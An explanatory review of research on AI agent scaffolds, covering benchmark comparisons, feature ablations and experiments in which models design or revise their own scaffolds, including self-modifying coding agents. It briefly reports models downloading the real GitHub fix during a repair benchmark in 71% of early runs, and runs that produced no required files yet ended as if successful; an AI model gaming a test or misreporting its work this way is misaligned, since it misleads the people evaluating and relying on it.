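The shrinking gain on repair tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The lead fell from 18 tasks to eight, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Hu and colleagues also cite public leaderboard scores, where OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. That drop is larger, but leaderboard entries aren't a controlled comparison.

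A more serious limitation is that all ten models ran with built-in reasoning switched off. If training has taught the models to do some of a scaffold's work in that reasoning, the experiment removed what might have made the scaffold unnecessary. It may therefore overstate how much OpenCode adds to these models in normal use.

Other evidence also leaves it unclear whether scaffolds help more or less as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a study on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The study's author predicted in advance that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most from its scaffold.

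Richer scaffolds don't always help with longer work, however. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long series of requests to change the same codebase. None of three richer scaffolds completed more series than mini-SWE-agent, and their results ranged from no difference to 29 points lower. The largest drop was for a GLM model, which broke existing features more often when it had more tools.

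### Why the comparisons disagree

A scaffold seems much less important when the models in a study differ widely in ability. Suppose a better scaffold adds exactly 10 points to any model's score. If three models average 58%, 60% and 62%, the scaffold accounts for about 90% of the variance in their scores. If they average 30%, 60% and 90%, it accounts for 4%. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, while Dan and colleagues included one that was clearly weaker than the others.

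The two studies also analyzed different kinds of variation. Zhang and colleagues compared average scores, and averaging removes much of the luck. Dan and colleagues split the variation among single attempts, which comes mostly from task difficulty and luck, so neither the model nor the scaffold explains much of it. Two of the three models also already solve more than 95% of the tasks, leaving few failures for a better scaffold to fix.

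The quality of the scaffolds also matters. Zhang and colleagues started from a deliberately bare scaffold that couldn't retry a failed tool call, and ended with one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Liu and Han compared finished products, all of which get the basics right. A scaffold that is badly connected to the benchmark can score much lower for reasons that have little to do with its method. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

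A scaffold can also score higher because the model can look up the answers. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Finally, the type of task matters. Repairing an issue usually means changing a few functions by a familiar routine, and developers have had years to train models for it. Recreating a program can take tens of thousands of lines, and a model has to decide what to investigate as well as what to write, so a scaffold has more to organise. But the results from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* show that more organisation can also hinder the model.

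Very small models are a special case because the scaffold may determine whether they produce any work to grade. Wang and Huang tested models that fit on a home graphics card in five scaffolds, including one of their own. In 127 of 357 runs, the system produced none of the required files, and 85 of those runs still ended as though nothing had gone wrong. Wang and Huang say their results can't settle whether the scaffold's advantage grows or shrinks with model size.

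### Which parts of a scaffold still help

Some parts of a scaffold resemble human problem-solving much more than others, but these comparisons are of whole scaffolds. Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench with two strong models.

| Feature added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
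| Sub-agents with jobs designed for this benchmark | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| A to-do list that the model keeps up to date | Small gain | Small gain |
| Sub-agents modelled on a software team | Loss | Loss |
| Shortening of long histories | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |

The software team had separate roles for analysing requirements, designing the program, writing code, writing tests and repairing defects. Of these features, it most closely resembles how people organise such work, and it made both models worse. The useful sub-agents had narrower jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. These results come from two models on one benchmark, but they fit the earlier finding that telling a model to follow test-driven development didn't help it resolve more issues.

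Li and colleagues looked at how models responded to failures during the command-line tasks. In a sample of 192 errors and other warning signs, the model began responding without a prompt from the scaffold 180 times. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the failure in a form the model could use. PI sets no time limit on commands, so in 34 runs the model waited for a final command that never finished and received no error. OpenHands stops a system that keeps repeating the same failed action, and it ended 48 runs because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit with the new text missing.

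In 2023, AutoGPT had to prompt its model to judge whether each step had worked. The strong models that Li and colleagues tested mostly did this unprompted, and the scaffold now acted more like an operating system than a teacher. Models still had trouble with final checks, and many of the remaining failures came when a system treated its own check as proof that it had finished. Using a separate coder and tester was meant to address this weakness.

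### Discovery or crutch?

A new model can stop needing a scaffold for two different reasons, and benchmark scores don't distinguish between them. The scaffold may have demonstrated a useful way of working, which developers then trained models to follow. Or it may have compensated for a weakness that training later removed by other means, in which case the scaffold did not contribute to the better model.

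Chain of thought is the best candidate for a discovery, because models still use it. Training has removed the need to ask for the steps, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they couldn't reason during the test.

It is harder to say how much prompting research contributed to trained reasoning. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek's instructions told the model to think before answering, an idea that prompting had made familiar. But the model learned to write longer reasoning, and it began rechecking its work without anyone having written a checking stage for it to copy.

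Writing test files looks less necessary, at least for a model like GPT-5.2, which did well on SWE-bench while writing hardly any. This isn't certain, since a model can work through a test case in its private reasoning without writing a file.

What a model learns can also be specific to the scaffold it trained in. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the same models before that training varied far less. Similarly, the small networks that absorbed a counting procedure then did worse on unfamiliar mixes of numbers. If a company trained its model on its own scaffold until the scaffold seemed unnecessary, part of what the model learned would be how that scaffold behaves.

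Chain of thought led to models trained to reason, but ARC Prize argues that even these models can automate work only where they know enough about the field and developers can check answers exactly. People can reason about things they know little about. If ARC Prize is right, training a scaffold's method into a model can be real progress and still leave the model dependent on people to prepare each new field for it.

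Guo and colleagues see current research moving toward internalisation, but they expect scaffolds to remain, with developers continuing to decide which behaviour to train into the model and which to leave in the program around it. That division could keep moving for years without showing whether any particular scaffold was a step toward general intelligence.

Chain of thought is also a poor guide to how often scaffolds turn out to be discoveries, since people remember it because it succeeded. A fair estimate would need a list of scaffolds made before anyone knew which would matter. To test a single scaffold more directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on records of the scaffold at work and another on the same amount of ordinary practice, then give both copies unfamiliar kinds of task in a scaffold neither had used. If the copy trained on the records did better, it would have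 learned something from the scaffold that was useful outside it.

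## Can models design their own scaffolds?

A model can take over a scaffold's work through training or, with its weights unchanged, by writing the scaffold itself. The second way matters for the argument about credit because people worked out most of the procedures described so far, from AlphaCodium's stages to the separate coder and tester. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) argues that if an engineer has to inspect the failures and redesign the scaffold for every new task, it is the engineer's understanding that improves.

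Suppose instead that a system fails several problems about lists, reads the records of its attempts and notices that most of the failures involved repeated values. It then adds a stage to its own scaffold that lists awkward inputs before any coding starts. If the new stage also helps with later problems about dates, rather than only fixing the original ones, the objection that people supplied the intelligence becomes much weaker. Either way, people may still have chosen the practice problems, the score and the procedure for making changes.

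### Automated searches for better scaffolds

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write scaffolds for the weaker GPT-3.5. Each candidate was a Python function that received a task and returned an answer, so GPT-4 could choose the prompts and the number and order of model calls. A program scored each candidate by its accuracy on practice questions and added it to an archive, which GPT-4 read before writing the next one. People wrote this loop and a small library of basic functions, chose the tasks, and usually supplied starting scaffolds, such as chain of thought and debate between several copies of a model.

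The best scaffold from the mathematics search solved 53.4% of the test questions, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed one. Scaffolds from the same search also scored 70 to 72 out of 100 on reading comprehension, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed one, but showed no clear gain on a test of many school and university subjects. On very small ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the best scaffold using GPT-3.5 scored only 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed one.

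In that search, GPT-4 never improved the scaffold it used to design the others. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the designer and the design are the same program. It starts as a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the records of its attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system scores the new version on a coding benchmark. It keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a later improvement may build on them.

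In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed, and so did the rules for keeping versions and choosing which one to modify next. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at modifying itself, since both are programming. That is reasonable for a coding agent, but it wouldn't hold for a system learning to negotiate or diagnose illness. The 50.0% score also comes from the benchmark that guided the search, though Zhang and colleagues report that the new features helped with other models and benchmarks too.

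Other systems give the model control over more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer much more information. Its search covers complete scaffolds, each in a single Python file that controls what a model stores, looks up and sees. The designer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt. In a text-classification search, the typical candidate scored 50.0% when the designer could read the full records and 34.6% when it could read only code and scores. People still supplied the designer's own scaffold,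 its instructions, the starting scaffolds, the tasks and the scoring method.

The scaffold that this search found averaged 73.1% on nine classification tasks not used in the search, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed scaffold. In mathematics, a scaffold that looks up solved problems raised scores by an average of 4.7 points over no lookup, but by only 1.3 over ordinary keyword search. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, a scaffold from the search scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. The better of the search's two starting scaffolds had scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which they call standard practice for the benchmark. They checked the code for task-specific text, but such a check would catch a copied answer more easily than a general-looking rule that happens to suit those tasks.

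Some of the features that these searches found resemble the ways people work together. GPT-4 came up with simulated human feedback and panels of experts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a form of peer review. A scaffold can therefore imitate human problem-solving even if no person designed it to. But the models may have recalled these methods rather than discovered them, because they were trained on a great deal of text about how people organise work, and GPT-4 also had debate among its starting examples.

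### Building a scaffold from five games

Lehmann and Vahdati ran the most direct test so far of whether a model can build a scaffold and improve it from experience. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules and scores higher by using fewer moves.

1. The model received a nearly empty project with instructions for connecting to a game and for calling itself. There was no strategy, no example of a solution and no suggested design. Working in the coding scaffold OpenCode, it wrote a program to play any of the games.
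2. An automatic check confirmed that the program could run and make moves in two of the games. If it couldn't, the model had up to ten chances to repair it. The program didn't need to play well.
3. The program played five development games. The model then saw its code, moves, scores and costs, and could change anything or leave the program alone.
4. The revised program played the same five games, and the model revised it once more.
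5. The researchers tested all three versions on the other 20 games, whose results the model never saw.

The experiment included seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the nine combinations was run three times, giving 27 lineages, each consisting of a first scaffold and its two revisions. No person edited the code or offered advice between stages.

On average, the two revisions raised scores by 8.42 points out of 100 on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit or a fairly useful one. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the adaptation gap:

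*G* = development gain − held-out gain = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points.

A positive gap means the development games make the improvement look bigger than it is elsewhere. (A gap of zero is not necessarily good, since a system that learns nothing also has one.) The first scaffolds scored about the same on both groups, 26.13 and 24.54, so the development games weren't much easier to begin with. The interval for the gap, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero, but the size of the gap depends heavily on one development game. Leaving that game out of the average reduces the gap to 3.02.

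The average change was small, but some lineages improved a lot and others got much worse. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. Many of these changes could be luck, because one unchanged scaffold scored from 43.4 to 55.4 across ten runs of the 20 games. But some were real. Lehmann and Vahdati retested one lineage that had improved a lot and another that had got much worse, three times each. The first gained about 31 points on average and the second lost about 17, and each moved in the same direction in every retest.

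Both lineages belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the successful one, the second revision raised the limit on decisions per game, improved the program's memory of completed levels and gave the model better descriptions of what it saw. That revision alone raised the held-out score from 29.2 to 53.6 at almost the same cost. In a third Sol lineage, the first revision replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. By the end of that lineage, the cost had fallen from $31.39 to $7.18 a game, and the score had fallen from 44.0 to 22.0. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's memory settings suggests that losing the earlier conversation may have lowered the score, but several other things changed at the same time.

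### Good first scaffolds, unreliable revisions

The first scaffolds' held-out scores ranged from zero to 97.14. GPT-6 Astra built all the first scaffolds that scored near the ceiling, and no other model's scored above 44.4. Astra's scaffolds also improved with revision, from an average of about 83 to 94, calculated from the published averages. Without Astra's three lineages, the average gain would fall from 2.80 points to 1.72. The strongest model may therefore be better at revising scaffolds as well as building them, though three lineages are too few to establish this.

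A high score doesn't show that Astra designed an exceptional scaffold, because the same model also played the games. Astra had already scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private games with a simple scaffold that preserved its reasoning. For some other models, Lehmann and Vahdati separated building from playing by having one model play with another's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 25 points lower with scaffolds built by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own, so models do differ in how well they build scaffolds. But weaker GPT-5.6 models gained only one to six points from using Sol's scaffolds instead of their own, which suggests that a good scaffold helps little when the model playing is too weak to use it.

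All 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code, although the instructions allowed leaving the previous version unchanged. Lehmann and Vahdati tried a simple rule of using whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games.

| Version used | Average held-out score | Gain over first version | Lineages better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 24.54 | – | – |
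| Always the last | 27.34 | 2.80 | 15 / 12 / 0 |
| Highest development score | 29.06 | 4.53 | 13 / 5 / 9 |
| Highest held-out score | 30.66 | 6.13 | 18 / 0 / 9 |

The 95% interval for the rule's gain, 0.81 to 8.68, excludes zero, but the researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. The bottom row shows the perfect choice, which nobody could make in practice because it requires knowing the held-out scores. Even that choice gains only about six points, so poor selection is only part of the problem, and the other part is that most of the revisions weren't very good.

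The models also had less chance to choose well than a human engineer would. While revising, they could test parts of their code but couldn't play the games with it, apart from the short automatic check, and they never saw the final version's development score. An engineer would normally try a change before adopting it. A fairer test of judgement would let the model do the same and then decide which version to keep.

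Longer and more cautious searches may work better. Lehmann and Vahdati cite RRSI, a system that limited the size of each edit, rejected weak edits, and reportedly improved on held-out tasks over 20 to 40 rounds. But they also cite a study in which 39 of 40 updates went through without trouble while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

### Scaffolds that people steered

Much better scaffolds exist for some of the same models. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports a score of 100 on all 25 public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its scaffold lets the model write a small program that simulates the game, check the program against the moves made so far, and test plans in it before making real moves. *VISTA* (2026) presents a scaffold built around the visual state of the game. Lehmann and Vahdati report that it also reached 100 with Opus 5.

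The scaffolds that Opus 5 built and revised averaged 39.95 on 20 of those games at the same level of effort. Sol's averaged 41.94 at its higher setting, not much more than the 38.3 Sol scored on all 25 games when OpenAI just switched on its two memory settings. So the models' own engineering may have added little beyond what a plain scaffold with a good memory provides.

The gap between 40 and 100 doesn't measure the value of human guidance. Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using the simulation on all 25 public games and picked the best, so no game was fully held out. Their system also kept a complete record of play and made about 600 model calls per game with Opus 5, versus about 18 for the self-built scaffolds. Spending alone doesn't explain the gap, though. Retrodict, another human-steered scaffold, reached 99.86 with Sol at about $26 a game, which was less per game than two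 of Sol's own first scaffolds cost.

Of the four methods tested with Claude Opus 4.8, the best let the playing agent decide when to ask a second agent to build or repair the simulation, and it scored 88.49. A fixed routine of repairing the simulation after every wrong prediction made the simulations more accurate but scored only 83.07. Lehmann and colleagues ran each method once, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that part of having a method is knowing when it isn't worth using. After reading the results, the researchers chose the version that left that decision to the model.

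The test of self-built scaffolds has limits. The games are public, so they may have been in some models' training data. Each lineage had only two revisions, and all of them learned from the same five games. People also supplied OpenCode, chose the form of the feedback and gave the instruction to balance score against cost. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that reliably detecting a true gain of three points with this design would take 126 lineages and about $85,000.

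### A better scaffold or more attempts?

An automated search runs each task many times, so it can raise scores without finding a better method. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a search with simpler ways of using the same budget. It tested three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2 and gave every approach five rounds.

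When the systems had no access to the tests that decide success, writing five separate solutions and letting the model pick one raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%. Revising the scaffold across all the tasks gave 67.4%, slightly worse than not revising it. When the systems could use the tests, revising each solution in turn solved 87.1% of tasks at least once in five rounds, compared with 82.0% for separate attempts and 79.0% for revising the scaffold.

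A reusable scaffold could still be more useful than a lucky retry if it helped with later tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, ten for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. In the final test, the revised scaffold raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, so the average did not change. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because it used so few tasks. Wang and colleagues also point out that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

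Researchers found much larger gains when a system changed its scaffold during a single ARC-AGI-3 game. They began with a version of VISTA that couldn't revise its own memory, then let the model rewrite its notes, instructions and tools as it played. Both versions could make up to 2,000 moves.

| What the model could change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
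| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, instructions and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The models wrote tools for jobs such as comparing two screens and marking routes. With full freedom to change the scaffold, Opus 4.8 did better than with the unchanged scaffold on 19 of the 25 games and worse on four. Each run was scored by the best result it reached at any point, so a later change that made play worse did not lower its score. Wang and colleagues scored the unchanged scaffold the same way, which keeps the comparison reasonably fair. On another set of long computer games, the gains were smaller, about six points with Opus 4.8 and four with GPT-5.4.

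This adaptation is closer to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill, because the model turns its own experience of an unfamiliar game into tools for playing it. But the model starts from a scaffold that people designed for such games, and the experiment doesn't test whether a tool made in one game helps in the next. Lehmann and Vahdati asked for something harder, a program that learns from five games and then plays 20 others whose rules it hasn't seen.

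### What would count as learning a method

People can apply a method in new situations and tell when not to use it. To show that a system acquires methods this way, an experiment would have to track one method from its discovery to its use on a different kind of task.

For example, researchers could give a system a plain coding scaffold, 20 engineering problems and the results of independent tests on its programs. They wouldn't diagnose its failures or choose among its versions of the scaffold. Suppose the system works out from its failures that its own tests repeat its misreadings of the task. It then has a second copy of the model write tests without seeing the code, tries this on a few problems and keeps the change. The researchers would then give it private tasks of other kinds, such as checking a budget or a proof, and see whether it used an independent checker where mistakes were likely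 and skipped it otherwise.

To show progress toward general intelligence, a system that redesigns its own scaffold would need to beat the same model in the original scaffold, with the same retry budget and access to feedback. It would also have to keep its earlier skills. Researchers would need to repeat the whole process from the start many times, because one successful series of redesigns could be luck. Providing a plain coding scaffold wouldn't invalidate the result, since people also learn with tools that others made, and both systems would have it.

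Hu and colleagues found that designs transferred from mathematics to reading, which is an early result of this type, but a fixed loop prompted GPT-4 to keep designing, and people decided where to apply the designs. A comparison with people would also have to count how much practice each needed. A system that needed thousands of failures to arrive at a check that a person adopts after three would have learned the method, but far less intelligently by Chollet's standard.
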